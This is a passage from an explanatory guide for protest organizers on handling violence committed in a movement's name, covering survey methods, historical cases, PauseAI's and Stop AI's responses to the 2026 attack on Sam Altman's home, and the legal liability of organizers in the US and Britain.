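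| Has government policy moved away from the demand? | Votes, official decisions and statements that cite the incident |
| Has repression increased? | Arrests, charges, bail conditions, refused permits and new laws |

A movement whose name anyone can use should add a fifth question: whether people know who was responsible. Pollsters could ask, "Which group, if any, do you think carried out this action?" and let people answer in their own words before showing them any names. If most of them name the movement, its organizers have little reason to hope it will benefit from contrast with those who escalated.

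Organizers can gather some useful evidence at almost no cost by comparing donations, new volunteers, cancelled subscriptions and attendance with the same weeks in earlier years. They can also count how many articles in a random sample of news coverage quote an activist. Berglund and colleagues did this with 60 articles and found that the share quoting activists roughly halved between April 2022 and June 2023. Steady attendance at meetings does not show that the wider public is unconcerned, because core supporters react least.

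Opinion surveys need a baseline from before the incident. In spring 2022 Social Change Lab commissioned three surveys of about 2,000 people each, before, during and after most of a series of climate protests, and found no loss of support for climate policies. The lab could get a baseline because it expected the protests. Organizers usually get no warning that a stranger will set fire to something in the movement's name, so they need to ask the same few questions regularly, perhaps every three months. Climate Matters' *Study of the month* advises protesters to check regularly whether a tactic still has public support.

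The follow-up survey should not be too early. In Barcelona, the estimated effect of the riots on support for the movement was close to zero or even positive among people interviewed within two days. It was clearly negative once the comparison covered at least five days before and after the riots. This is partly because very few people answered in the first days, but Muñoz and Anduiza also think opinion took a few days to change. A survey after about a week and another after two or three months would show both the drop in support and any recovery.

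It also helps to ask about support for an unrelated movement, such as a trade union campaign. If that support falls by the same amount, people may simply have become tired of protest in general or more reluctant to give pollsters a favourable answer.

### How many people to survey

A five-point drop in support would matter to most movements, but small surveys often miss it. Suppose that support falls from 50% to 45%, and that the movement surveys a fresh random sample before and after. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number of people it needs in each survey is

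*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are support before and after, 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. With these numbers,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,560.

The movement therefore needs about 1,560 responses in each survey, or 3,120 in total. Real surveys usually need more because pollsters give some answers extra weight to make the sample resemble the population, which makes the results less precise.

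| Way of detecting a five-point drop | Responses needed |
|---|---|
| Two separate random samples | 1,560 in each |
| The same, if weighting raises the requirement by 30% | 2,030 in each |
| The same people interviewed twice | About 460 who answer both times |
| Two separate samples, looking only at weak supporters who make up 35% of the public | About 4,460 in each |

Interviewing the same people twice requires far fewer participants because most of them will not change their minds, which reduces random variation. A sample of 460 is enough if 10% of people stop supporting the movement and 5% start. If 81% of participants return for the second interview, as in the M25 study, the movement should start with about 570. The drawback is that the first interview may make people pay more attention to the protest.

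Ordinary polls are often too small to detect modest drops in support. YouGov's *Protests* (2026) surveyed 1,140 American adults. Two separate polls of that size would have about a 67% chance of detecting a five-point drop, and weighting would lower that chance. The Barcelona samples were large enough to detect a 10-point drop, but would have had only about a 40% chance of detecting a five-point drop. Organizers who see "no significant change" after an incident should check the sample size before concluding that the incident did no harm.

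A larger movement could also pay for the missing experiment on shared names. Half the participants would read that a group with the movement's name had smashed windows, and the other half would read the same report about a group with a different name. Everyone would then rate a peaceful chapter of the movement. To detect a difference of 0.24 points on a 7-point scale, the size of the moderates' gain in the first experiment of 2022, the movement would need about 790 people for each version. It could run the experiment before any real incident, while it still had time to change who may use its name.

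## Responding when an outsider escalates

When a stranger attacks someone for a cause, the movement's organizers have to respond long before surveys can measure the harm. Reporters want a comment the same day, and worried supporters want to know what happens next. The movement responds mostly through what it says and whether it carries on with its own plans.

| Response | Best case for it | Main risk |
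|---|---|---|
| Condemn the act at once | Possible imitators learn that the movement won't applaud them, and the victims hear that it wants them safe | Organizers may condemn something they have misunderstood |
| State any connection without general comment | Reporters get facts they can check, and nobody prejudges a trial | It sounds cold if somebody nearly died |
| Refuse to denounce | Militants keep listening to moderates, and the authorities can't easily turn one against the other | Silence looks like approval |
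| Suspend the campaign | The next protest can't turn into another attack | One violent person can stop everyone else |
| Offer supporters another way to act | Frightened or angry people get something useful to do and someone to talk to | It can look like recruiting on the back of an attack |

A movement has to choose whether to condemn the act, stay neutral, or refuse to denounce it. Whichever it chooses, it can also call a pause or offer other work.

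Neutrality makes most sense when the act is minor or the facts are unclear. If a movement condemns every window a stranger breaks, people will read its silence about the next one as approval. XR UK avoided that problem by staying neutral about the Heathrow drone flights. But staying neutral about an attempt to kill someone would make people think worse of the movement.

### Hedges and Graeber on the black bloc

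On 28 January 2012, Occupy protesters in Oakland, California, tried to take over an empty convention centre. Some of them fought with the police, who arrested about 400 people. Nine days later the journalist Chris Hedges published "The Cancer in Occupy", an essay arguing that black bloc protesters gave the authorities an excuse for repression and frightened away the ordinary people whose numbers were Occupy's main strength. He wanted the movement to reject black bloc protesters completely.

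David Graeber, an anthropologist who had helped plan the first Occupy camp in New York, replied in an open letter. He pointed out that a black bloc is a tactic, which different people use for different reasons, so there is no organization to throw out. The word "cancer" alarmed him because people who think of others as a disease may feel entitled to use force against them. He wrote that self-appointed peacekeepers had physically attacked other activists at earlier protests. He also cited Gandhi, who opposed an Indian nationalist's murder of a British official in 1909 but, in Graeber's telling, refused to denounce the murderer.

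Hedges worried mainly about what the public would see, and the Barcelona survey suggests he had reason to. Graeber objected to the target of the criticism. Organizers can accept both points by condemning a specific act without condemning the many others who dress or think like the person who did it.

The exchange didn't settle anything within Occupy. It also can't show whether denouncing the black bloc would have saved the movement, because police had cleared the main camps in New York and Oakland in November 2011, more than two months before either man wrote.

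### Hong Kong's rule against splitting

In 2019 millions of people in Hong Kong joined protests against a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China. Many of them believed that quarrels between moderates and militants had weakened the city's previous mass movement, in 2014. They adopted a norm of not splitting, so peaceful marchers would not publicly disown those who fought the police. One slogan compared the protesters to brothers climbing the same mountain, each in his own way. The norm resembled the St Paul Principles, but no organizations had met to sign it.

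The best argument for the norm is that it kept a leaderless movement together for months. Francis Lee and colleagues surveyed people at the protests and found that large majorities thought peaceful and confrontational action worked best together. The norm also allowed some regret. In August, protesters at the airport tied up two men from the mainland, one of them a journalist, and the next day others stood in the arrivals hall with signs apologizing.

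The violence became much worse in November. An attacker set fire to a man who was arguing with protesters, and a 70-year-old cleaner died after a brick hit him during a clash between protesters and local residents. Less than two weeks later, pro-democracy candidates won control of 17 of the city's 18 district councils on a record turnout. The government had already withdrawn the bill. In June 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law that made most organized opposition impossible.

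The evidence doesn't show that the norm caused either the election victory or the security law. Anger at the police and the government could have won the election without it, and Beijing might have passed the law no matter how the moderates had behaved. The election does show that a movement can refuse to denounce militants and still win votes, at least where much of the public already blames the government for the violence. Campaigners against a private company in a democracy usually can't count on the public to blame their opponent in the same way.

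### Gandhi after Chauri Chaura

By early 1922 Gandhi had led more than a year of noncooperation with British rule in India and was about to begin mass civil disobedience in the district of Bardoli. On 4 February police in Chauri Chaura, a small town in northern India, fired on a crowd of protesters and killed several. The crowd drove the police into their station and burned it down, killing 22 or 23 policemen.

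About a week later, Gandhi persuaded the leaders of the Indian National Congress to suspend the campaign, and he fasted for five days as penance. The Congress leaders also asked supporters to turn instead to what they called constructive work, such as spinning cloth, running schools and recruiting members.

Chauri Chaura was far from Bardoli, but many of the people responsible for the violence had enrolled as volunteers in the movement and pledged to stay nonviolent. The historian Shahid Amin later found that local peasants had acted in Gandhi's name with their own ideas of what he wanted, a familiar problem in movements that anyone can join by name.

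The decision dismayed many of Gandhi's allies. Jawaharlal Nehru, who was in prison at the time, later asked why a crowd in a remote place should be able to end a national struggle. The British arrested Gandhi in March and sentenced him to six years, of which he served about two. The next nationwide campaign of civil disobedience did not begin until 1930.

Nobody can tell whether the suspension prevented more killings or threw away the campaign's best chance. Nehru came to think that the movement had already been losing its discipline, so it might have faded anyway. Gandhi apparently changed his view of the trade-off. Before the Salt March of 1930, he wrote that civil disobedience, once begun, must not stop this time, even though everyone should try to restrain violence. He continued the campaign that April when revolutionaries raided armouries in Chittagong.

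Gandhi's later position suits a large movement better. Under the invented figures used earlier, a movement of XR's size would suffer a serious breach in most years. If it suspended all action after each one, it would be inactive much of the time, and an opponent could stop it at will by sending a provocateur. Suspending action also requires someone who can call a halt, and XR's chapters would have had no duty to obey.

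A short, local pause avoids most of these problems. Organizers can call off protests at the victim's home or workplace for a few days, while emotions are high and the police may be nervous, and carry on elsewhere.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a lit bottle of fuel at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The bottle, thrown at two neighbouring houses that Altman owned, set fire to the top of a driveway gate but injured nobody. *Criminal Complaint*, by the FBI agent Villalobos (2026), alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw it. At about 5 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters, hit its glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a lighter.

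He was also carrying a document in three parts. The first, "Your Last Warning", said that he had killed or tried to kill Altman and that he had to "lead by example" if he was going to call on others to kill. It listed the names and apparent addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. The second part was about human extinction, and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. Moreno-Gama seems to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college in Texas that day.

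| Date in 2026 | What happened in the case |
|---|---|
| 12 April | A housekeeper finds a gun in a hotel room registered to Moreno-Gama. |
| 13 April | Federal prosecutors charge him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. |
| Early May | He pleads not guilty to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson. The judge agrees to a mental health evaluation. |
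| June | The press learns that police are looking for a possible accomplice. |
| 8 July | The state court schedules a preliminary hearing, at which a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial, for 19 August. |

The explosives charge carries 5 to 20 years in prison, according to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026). The chief federal prosecutor in San Francisco added that his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that it was meant to change public policy.

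Public defender Diamond Ward described her client as a kind person who had publicly argued for peaceful measures against the dangers of AI, and she blamed a mental health crisis, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). In July she said that he had been in acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was now receiving treatment, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported. His diagnosis made him eligible for diversion, which offers treatment in place of prosecution, but the defence was not pursuing it then. He had not yet stood trial and is presumed innocent.

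### What PauseAI and Stop AI did

Both groups condemned the attack and denied that Moreno-Gama had ever been a member. PauseAI also published what it knew about him. He had joined its public Discord chat server about two years earlier and had posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had found one ambiguous and warned him. He had attended no events, joined no campaigns and received no support.

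PauseAI banned him after hearing of the attack. A moderator then began removing his messages, as was usual after a ban, until colleagues realized that investigators might need them. PauseAI also disclosed the removals. This was embarrassing, but much better than having a reporter discover that messages had vanished on the morning of an arrest.

One of his posts, from 3 December 2025, read "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act", according to Goldman. It could have come from a would-be attacker or from someone who wanted to write to Congress. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US stressed that her organization was separate from the global server and that he had gone no further in its volunteer intake process.

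Stop AI gave its account in a post on X on 14 April, four days after the attack. The attacker was the newcomer who had gone silent on its public forum after learning that speaking about violence would get him banned. The rule kept talk of violence off the forum, but it also ended the conversation. A moderator could have given the same answer and privately asked him why he wanted to know. This would probably have revealed nothing, since most people who ask about this are harmless, but it would have taken only about a minute.

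PauseAI's condemnation was prompt and unqualified. It gave facts specific enough for others to check, including two that were unflattering to PauseAI. According to *Some key events described in the Atlantic article*, PauseAI had taken a similar line with Stop AI co-founder Sam Kirchner, disavowing him by name.

The statement also had weaknesses. More than half of it dealt with other matters, mainly why PauseAI exists and how commentators were exploiting the attack. Those arguments could have waited a few days. PauseAI also called the attack the work of "a lone individual", which it had no way of knowing. Two months later, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel on 8 April to ask for a late checkout. She may have had nothing to do with the attack, but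 PauseAI would have been safer saying only that it knew of nobody else involved.

PauseAI's claim that he had "no role" caused a different problem, because Garry's List's *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, a hostile and partisan article, asserted that he had held six "community roles" within PauseAI. Both could be true, since a "role" on Discord is a label attached to an account, and many servers let newcomers pick several, for example to show their country or interests. Nobody has confirmed that this explains the six, but a reader who sees both statements could easily conclude that PauseAI lied. If accurate, "He held no position, and his account carried labels that any user can choose" would have been clearer.

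Other attacks on PauseAI came from less identifiable sources. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* drew attention to an exposé of Acutus, a news site that had accused AI safety advocates of "anti-technology extremism" after the attack. One of the site's journalists apparently did not exist. PauseAI has an obvious interest in the story. The newsletter Obsolete reported that two journalists had connected an account called "John Doomer" to Build American AI, an industry-backed campaign. Two weeks before the attack, the account had posted a picture of an assault rifle in response to a warning about AI. Organizers should check that one of their supporters wrote a violent post before they apologize for it.

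The effect of the condemnations is unclear. Fortune still ran a story about groups "facing questions", but the coverage might have been far worse if PauseAI had said nothing. Nobody has published surveys of PauseAI's support just before and after the attack.

### Does talk of extinction make people violent?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI safety campaigners, argued that the groups still bore some responsibility. She told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalize young, anxious people who are looking for a purpose, "even without explicit calls for violence". She accepted that Elmore had never advocated violence but accused her of raising the stakes. Weiss-Blatt reasoned that if people keep hearing that everyone is about to die, it shouldn't be surprising when one of them does something extreme.

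The Kirchner case gives her argument some support. According to Techdirt, he had said that almost anything he did was justifiable because OpenAI was going to kill every living thing. Tech Policy Press' *Less apocalyptic rhetoric can help mitigate anti-tech violence* likewise blames recent attacks on an increasingly dangerous narrative about AI, though it argues that AI leaders should remain open about the risks.

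PauseAI replies that the fear already exists because many experts and AI developers say publicly that the technology could be catastrophic. If peaceful movements stayed silent, it argues, "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone" would have nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, similarly argued for giving people "something other than violence to do". In a later message to supporters, *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, PauseAI acknowledged that some felt desperate and had lost faith in democracy. It told them that violence was morally wrong and unhelpful, and that a pause was achievable.

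Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing groups that want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. His *War Against Technology* (2026) traces the violence back decades and includes arson by anarchist cells, whose ideas owe little to PauseAI. In *A Silent Escalation* (2026), he also warns against treating legitimate concerns as a security threat. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, takes the same view of PauseAI and Stop AI. Lubrano told Goldman that ignoring such concerns can breed resentment, as it did among the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.

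Lubrano is right that the aims differ, but this doesn't fully answer Weiss-Blatt. Her claim is about effects, and a group with entirely peaceful aims could still frighten a few readers into violence.

Her claim and PauseAI's can both be true. Suppose that a movement's warnings increase the number of seriously frightened people by a proportion *g*. A share *s* of all frightened people then take part in its peaceful activities, which reduces each participant's chance of violence by a proportion *d*. If everyone starts with the same risk, the movement multiplies the expected amount of violence by

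(1 + *g*)(1 − *sd*).

With invented values of 50% for *g*, 20% for *s* and 50% for *d*, the result is 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, or 35% more violence. If the warnings frighten only 5% more people, because most have already heard them elsewhere, the result is 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945, or about 5% less. In the first case, the movement would have to involve two-thirds of frightened people to keep violence from rising. The argument therefore depends on how many frightened people the movement draws in and how many it frightens who would otherwise have stayed calm.

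The April attack is weak evidence about either number. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), which blames doom rhetoric, notes that the suspect's document cited forecasts by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". He could have read those without hearing of PauseAI. But he had spent two years on the server of a peaceful movement without joining any of its campaigns. Being on a chat server that anyone can read did not give him enough of whatever restraint organized activism provides.

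If he was psychotic, the case is weaker evidence for everyone who cites it. What he had read could still have influenced him, since a person's surroundings can shape a delusion, but he might have fixated on a different target in another year.

Violence over AI may also have sources other than fear of extinction. Days before the attack, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers" (Rinehart, 2026, *A violent reaction to AI is bubbling*). *Beyond Misuse*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, argues that AI's effects on society, including on jobs, are creating conditions that have historically led to political violence. Some experts also blame the industry's own enthusiasts, saying their talk of AI as inevitable can make people desperate (Combs, 2026, *'AI evangelism' is contributing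 to anti-tech extremism, experts say*).

Better evidence would come from several kinds of study:

- The suspect's messages and devices could show whether he became frightened before or after he joined the server, and when his illness began. Fear that came first would help PauseAI's case, while a calm newcomer who grew steadily more desperate there would help Weiss-Blatt's.
- An experiment could give people either a warning about extinction or a milder warning about AI, and add an invitation to a peaceful campaign for half of each group. Weiss-Blatt's theory predicts more approval of violence after the extinction warning. PauseAI's predicts that the invitation reduces it.
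- PauseAI could phone a random half of its newcomers and invite them to a meeting, then survey everyone six months later. This would test whether taking part makes frightened people more patient.
- Researchers could compile all attacks over AI and record what each attacker had read and which groups they had belonged to. They would need the same information about peaceful people with similar fears for comparison.

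The experiments would measure attitudes, and very few people who say in a survey that violence is justified ever attack anyone. Still, they would be more informative than arguing over a single arrest.

Campaigners can reduce the risk without hiding what they believe. The dangerous step in Kirchner's reported reasoning was to conclude that such a large threat permitted almost any action. A speaker who warns about extinction can reject that conclusion in the same speech, explain how uncertain the forecasts are, and end with something the audience can do that week. Tech Policy Press' *To mitigate anti-tech violence, strengthen democracy* similarly recommends that governments address the public's legitimate concerns and focus their monitoring narrowly on signs of violent intent.

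### The first day

The April case suggests an order for the first day's work. The times are only a guide, and a small group may need longer.

1. **Safety, immediately.** Anyone who knows something that could prevent another attack phones the police before doing anything else. If a list of targets is circulating, organizers make sure the police have it and never repost it, even to criticize it. They call off protests near the victim and check on their own staff and volunteers, who may receive threats.
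2. **Evidence, within half an hour.** One person tells every moderator in writing to delete nothing and switches off automatic deletion. They save the suspect's messages with dates and account details, along with any warnings and event records. Then they can ban the account without removing its posts.
3. **The connection, within about three hours.** Two people search membership lists, event sign-ups, donations, chat servers and volunteer records, and ask the chapters most likely to have met the suspect. They sort the answers into what they have confirmed, what they looked for and did not find, and what they have not checked. A matching username is only a lead.
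4. **One statement, as soon as the search allows.** It condemns the act and gives the confirmed facts, and every spokesperson uses the same text.
5. **Messages to chapters, straight afterwards.** Each chapter gets the statement, the name of the person handling press calls and a request to keep any relevant messages. It also gets something for worried members to do, such as a meeting that evening or a letter to a legislator.
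6. **Corrections, from then on.** Someone keeps a dated list of changes at the bottom of the statement and asks news outlets to fix serious mistakes.

Saving evidence has to come before the search because moderators will otherwise follow their usual routine, as PauseAI's did. The search comes before the full statement because a false denial does more damage than a delay. If reporters call before then, the press officer can condemn the attack and promise an answer about any connection by a set time. Chapters should get a two-line note early asking them to refer calls to the press officer, or some will improvise.

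A statement for a case like this one could be very short:

> Someone attacked Sam Altman's home this morning. We condemn the attack and are relieved that nobody was hurt. The man police have arrested appears to have had an account on our public chat server, where we once warned him about a message. So far we have found no record of him at our events or in any position with us. We have kept his messages for the police. We will update this page if we learn more.

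"So far we have found no record" is weaker than "he had no role", but it will still be true if a chapter in Texas finds his name on a sign-up sheet the next morning. The text also leaves out whether he acted alone, why he did it and whether he is guilty.

Even official details can change. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) put the attack at about 4 a.m. and the suspect's next reported move less than an hour later, whereas the FBI's times for the two events are 83 minutes apart. Organizers don't need to repeat such details. When they get something wrong, they should leave the original wording visible beside the correction, since critics will have saved a copy.

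## Limiting legal liability for what others do

An injured person can still sue a movement's organizers, and a prosecutor can still charge them, even if the movement tells reporters that a stranger's act was not its own. Courts look at what the organizers themselves did before, during and after the act. The table shows the main legal routes in the United States and Britain as of early December 2026.

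| Legal route | What exposes an organizer | Settled | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil claim in the United States | Authorizing, directing or ratifying an unlawful act | Belonging to the same group as the culprit is not enough | Whether carelessness in leading a protest is enough |
| Conspiracy charge in England | Agreeing to a plan that breaks the law | The organizer need not take part in the action | How much general encouragement amounts to joining a plan |
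| Injunction against "persons unknown" | Doing what the order forbids, or knowingly helping someone else do it | An order can bind people whom nobody has identified yet | How far such orders may restrict protest |
| Ban under British terrorism law | Belonging to the banned group or inviting support for it | Serious property damage can count as terrorism | Whether the ban on Palestine Action is lawful, and when a stranger's act counts as the group's |

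### Authorized, directed or ratified

The leading American case is *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1982. In 1966 Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began boycotting white merchants after local officials ignored their demands for racial equality. Some people enforced the boycott violently, firing shots at a house and throwing a brick at a windshield. In 1969 Charles Evers, a field secretary of the NAACP, told a crowd of several hundred that if any of them used "racist stores", "we're gonna break your damn neck".

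The merchants sued, and after an eight-month trial with 144 witnesses, a Mississippi judge held 130 defendants liable on three theories of conspiracy, according to the US Supreme Court. Each defendant could have been made to pay the full damages, but the Court overturned the judgment.

They set out three ways in which Evers could have been responsible for other people's violence:

1. He authorized, directed or ratified a specific unlawful act. To ratify an act is to adopt it afterwards as one's own.
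2. His speeches were likely to incite lawless action, and such action followed within a reasonable time.
3. His speeches were evidence that he had also given someone specific instructions to use violence.

Evers's threat was not enough under any of these, partly because the trial judge had not found that any violence followed it. Nearly all the violence identified in 1966 came weeks or months after a different speech Evers gave that April. Ordinary members have even more protection, since they are liable for belonging to a group only if the group had unlawful aims and they intended to further those aims.

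The US Supreme Court also cleared the NAACP itself, because there was no finding that it had ratified the violence or that Evers or any other member had "actual or apparent authority" to commit it. Actual authority is permission the organization gave. Apparent authority exists when the organization's own conduct leads outsiders to reasonably believe it gave permission.

The same reasoning protects a national body from claims about its branches. A separate opinion in the 1966 US Supreme Court case *NAACP v. Overstreet* argued that a general finding of "agency" or "affiliation" with an independent branch should not be enough to make the national body liable. The full Court later adopted much of this view in *Claiborne*. In *Tsilimos v. NAACP* (1988), a Georgia appeals court applied it to the NAACP's branch in Vidalia and added that the national body had no duty to repudiate the branch's actions.

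This ruling helps a movement made up of self-governing chapters. The justices required proof that the NAACP had approved the violence, even though it had far more power over its local groups than XR has.

XR's Principle 10 gives everyone advance permission to act in XR's name, which raises a question that *Claiborne* does not resolve. Someone hurt by an XR action in the United States could argue that the principle gave the people who carried it out apparent authority. XR could reply that the permission covers only actions that fit its principles, which exclude violence. That reply should work well against a claim over an assault, but less well against one over a roadblock that delayed an ambulance, because XR's principles allow roadblocks.

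### Mckesson and negligence

DeRay Mckesson, a prominent Black Lives Matter activist, has spent years in court over a rock that nobody accuses him of throwing. On 9 July 2016 he joined a protest in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, after police shot and killed Alton Sterling, a Black man. Protesters looted a shop, threw water bottles at police and went onto a highway. Someone threw a rock or piece of concrete that hit police officer John Ford in the face. Ford lost teeth and suffered a concussion and lasting damage to his vision.

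Ford sued both Mckesson and Black Lives Matter. In 2019 the federal Fifth Circuit appeals court agreed to dismiss the claim against Black Lives Matter because Ford had not plausibly shown that it was an organization he could sue. The court also dismissed his claims that Mckesson had joined a conspiracy or was liable for the attacker's actions as an employer would be. That left only the claim that Mckesson had led the protest negligently.

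| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The Fifth Circuit allows the negligence claim to proceed. |
| 2020 | The US Supreme Court sets that decision aside because Louisiana's law is unclear. |
| 2022 | Louisiana's highest court confirms that state law recognizes a duty "not to negligently precipitate the crime of a third party". |
| 2023 | The Fifth Circuit holds that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, does not bar the claim. |
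| 2024 | The US Supreme Court declines to hear the case. A trial judge then rules for Mckesson, finding no evidence that he led the protest. |
| 19 March 2026 | The Fifth Circuit reverses that ruling by two votes to one and sends the claim to a jury. |

According to FindLaw's *Can a Protest Leader Be Sued for Negligence When Crimes Occur?*, the 2023 decision was the first in which a federal court held that a protest organizer could be liable for simple negligence over a participant's acts. The judges reconciled the decision with *Claiborne* by reasoning that Mckesson had "directed" his own wrong, which was leading an illegal protest that would foreseeably turn violent. Judge Don Willett disagreed. He read *Claiborne* as requiring that the leader authorized, directed or ratified a specific wrong committed by someone else.

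Under the majority's view, a leader may have to pay for violence that he did not want but should have expected, while under Willett's, a leader who never approved of throwing rocks is not liable.

The evidence the majority relied on in the Fifth Circuit's *Ford v. McKesson* (2026) should worry well-known activists. Local organizers had invited Mckesson's team, and he had passed on details of the protest to more than 250,000 Twitter followers. Ford testified that a crowd followed Mckesson and that Mckesson told people to go into the road. In a later lawsuit over the arrests, Mckesson's lawyers cited his "leadership" as a reason he could represent the other protesters. The judges also noted that he had refused to condemn violence in a television interview.

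Judge Carolyn Dineen King, who dissented, thought this showed only that Mckesson was a leader of the movement. Mckesson had testified that hundreds of people planned things around the protest and that no formal planning group existed. King concluded that he had come to Baton Rouge as a guest. She also pointed out that Ford first testified that he heard no orders, then changed his answer when his own lawyer questioned him. The rock might have hit Ford whatever Mckesson did, because the crowd, by Ford's account, had been throwing things all day. Nobody has shown that the person who threw it was a protester.

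King's strongest argument is that if organizers are liable for any foreseeable violence, an opponent can threaten to attack a planned march, and the organizers can no longer say they didn't foresee trouble. The majority called this worry unfounded because a leader must have organized and directed the protesters' actions to be liable.

No jury had heard the case when the ACLU published *Fifth Circuit Rules Against Civil Rights Activist DeRay Mckesson* (2026) on the day of the ruling, and Ford may still lose. The First Amendment decision binds federal courts only in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, and the duty of care comes from Louisiana law. But an organizer can suffer from a case like this without losing it, and Mckesson had already been a defendant for almost a decade.

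His case also shows a weakness of having no organization. After the claim against Black Lives Matter failed, Ford could still pursue the movement's most recognizable activist. Jo Freeman warned that the press would choose spokespeople for a movement that refused to appoint any, and plaintiffs may choose defendants in the same way.

### Greenpeace and the Dakota Access Pipeline

In 2016 and 2017 the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe led protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline in North Dakota, and Greenpeace was one of many groups that supported the protests. The pipeline company, Energy Transfer, accused Greenpeace of defamation, conspiracy, trespass and other wrongs. Its lawyers told the jury that Greenpeace had paid protesters, organized training and supplied equipment for protesters to lock themselves to machinery. Greenpeace said its part in the protests had been very limited.

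In March 2025 the jury awarded Energy Transfer more than $660 million. It found Greenpeace USA liable on every claim, and Greenpeace International and Greenpeace Fund liable on some. In October the trial judge cut the damages to $345 million, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Greenpeace ordered to pay USD660 million to Energy Transfer*. He entered final judgment on 27 February 2026.

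Energy Transfer planned to ask the North Dakota Supreme Court to restore the original defamation and conspiracy awards, KVRR reported in *Pipeline developer goes to ND Supreme Court*. By early May 2026 the Greenpeace groups had asked for a new trial, according to Beecher Local's *North Dakota Supreme Court sides with Energy Transfer in Greenpeace fight* (2026), and they intended to appeal if they didn't get one.

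Greenpeace International had also sued in the Netherlands, using European rules against lawsuits meant to silence critics. On 7 May the North Dakota Supreme Court ordered the trial court to block that case with a "narrowly tailored" injunction, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Energy Transfer LP v. Greenpeace International*. The court did not decide in that order whether the verdict was right.

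The Greenpeace case is a weaker guide to liability for other people's acts than its size suggests, because much of it concerned what Greenpeace itself had published. An organization is responsible for its own statements regardless of what its chapters do. Juries also don't explain their verdicts, so nobody can tell how much the training mattered. The case does show that dividing an organization into several legal entities may not protect any of them if a jury believes that each took part.

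### Conspiracy and injunctions in England

Under English law, organizers can be guilty of conspiracy before anyone has blocked a road, because the crime is complete once people agree to commit an offence and intend to go ahead. Since June 2022, a statute has defined public nuisance to include intentionally or recklessly causing the public serious inconvenience without a reasonable excuse. The maximum sentence is ten years.

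In July 2024 a judge jailed five Just Stop Oil activists for planning the M25 motorway protests of November 2022. Before the protests they had joined a video call to recruit people to climb the gantries over the road, and a journalist recorded it. The charge concerned the plan, so it made no difference whether a defendant had climbed a gantry. Roger Hallam, who had spoken on the call, received five years and the other four received four years each. The Court of Appeal later reduced the sentences to between two and a half and four years.

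Knowing about a plan does not by itself make someone part of it. XR UK's 2019 agreement with the Heathrow drone planners would have been useful evidence that it had not joined their plan, because the agreement denied them XR's resources. But English law also punishes people who encourage or assist a crime while believing that someone will commit it, even if they never agreed to anything. Teaching people their legal rights carries little risk under this rule, much less than explaining how to climb a particular gantry next Monday.

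Companies and public bodies can also ask a civil court for an injunction, an order that forbids certain acts at certain places. Anyone who knowingly breaks it is in contempt of court and can go to prison for up to two years. In November 2021 a court sentenced nine Insulate Britain activists to between three and six months in prison for breaking an injunction that protected the M25.

Injunctions used to work best against opponents whose names and addresses were known. In a 2023 case about Travellers' camps, the UK Supreme Court confirmed that judges can also bind "persons unknown", including people who have not yet done or threatened anything. The claimant must show a compelling need, and the order must be limited in time and place. High Court judges have since applied the ruling to protests, though how far it should apply to them is less certain.

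These orders avoid the difficulty of suing a movement that has no members. When the fuel company Valero obtained one in January 2024, it described some of the defendants as unknown people protesting in connection with Just Stop Oil, Extinction Rebellion or Insulate Britain. Someone who started an Extinction Rebellion chapter the following week could have come under the order by protesting under that name at one of Valero's sites.

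### When the government bans the name

On 5 July 2025 a ban on the protest group Palestine Action took effect under the Terrorism Act 2000. Huda Ammori had co-founded the group in 2020 to shut down the British operations of Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms manufacturer. Its activists sprayed paint, broke equipment and damaged buildings. The Act treats serious damage to property as terrorism if it is done to advance a political cause and is designed to influence the government or intimidate the public.

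Police counted 385 actions by the group, and the government assessed three of them (about 0.8%) as terrorism. Officials told the Home Secretary at the time that no British government had previously banned an organization for serious property damage.

A ban changes the law for everyone connected with the name. The Court of Appeal's *Ammori v SSHD* (2026) lists the main offences:

| Act | Maximum sentence |
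|---|---|
| Belonging to the group, or claiming to | 14 years |
| Inviting support for it, or arranging a meeting to support it | 14 years |
| Giving or raising money for it | 14 years |
| Publicly displaying something that arouses reasonable suspicion of support | 6 months |

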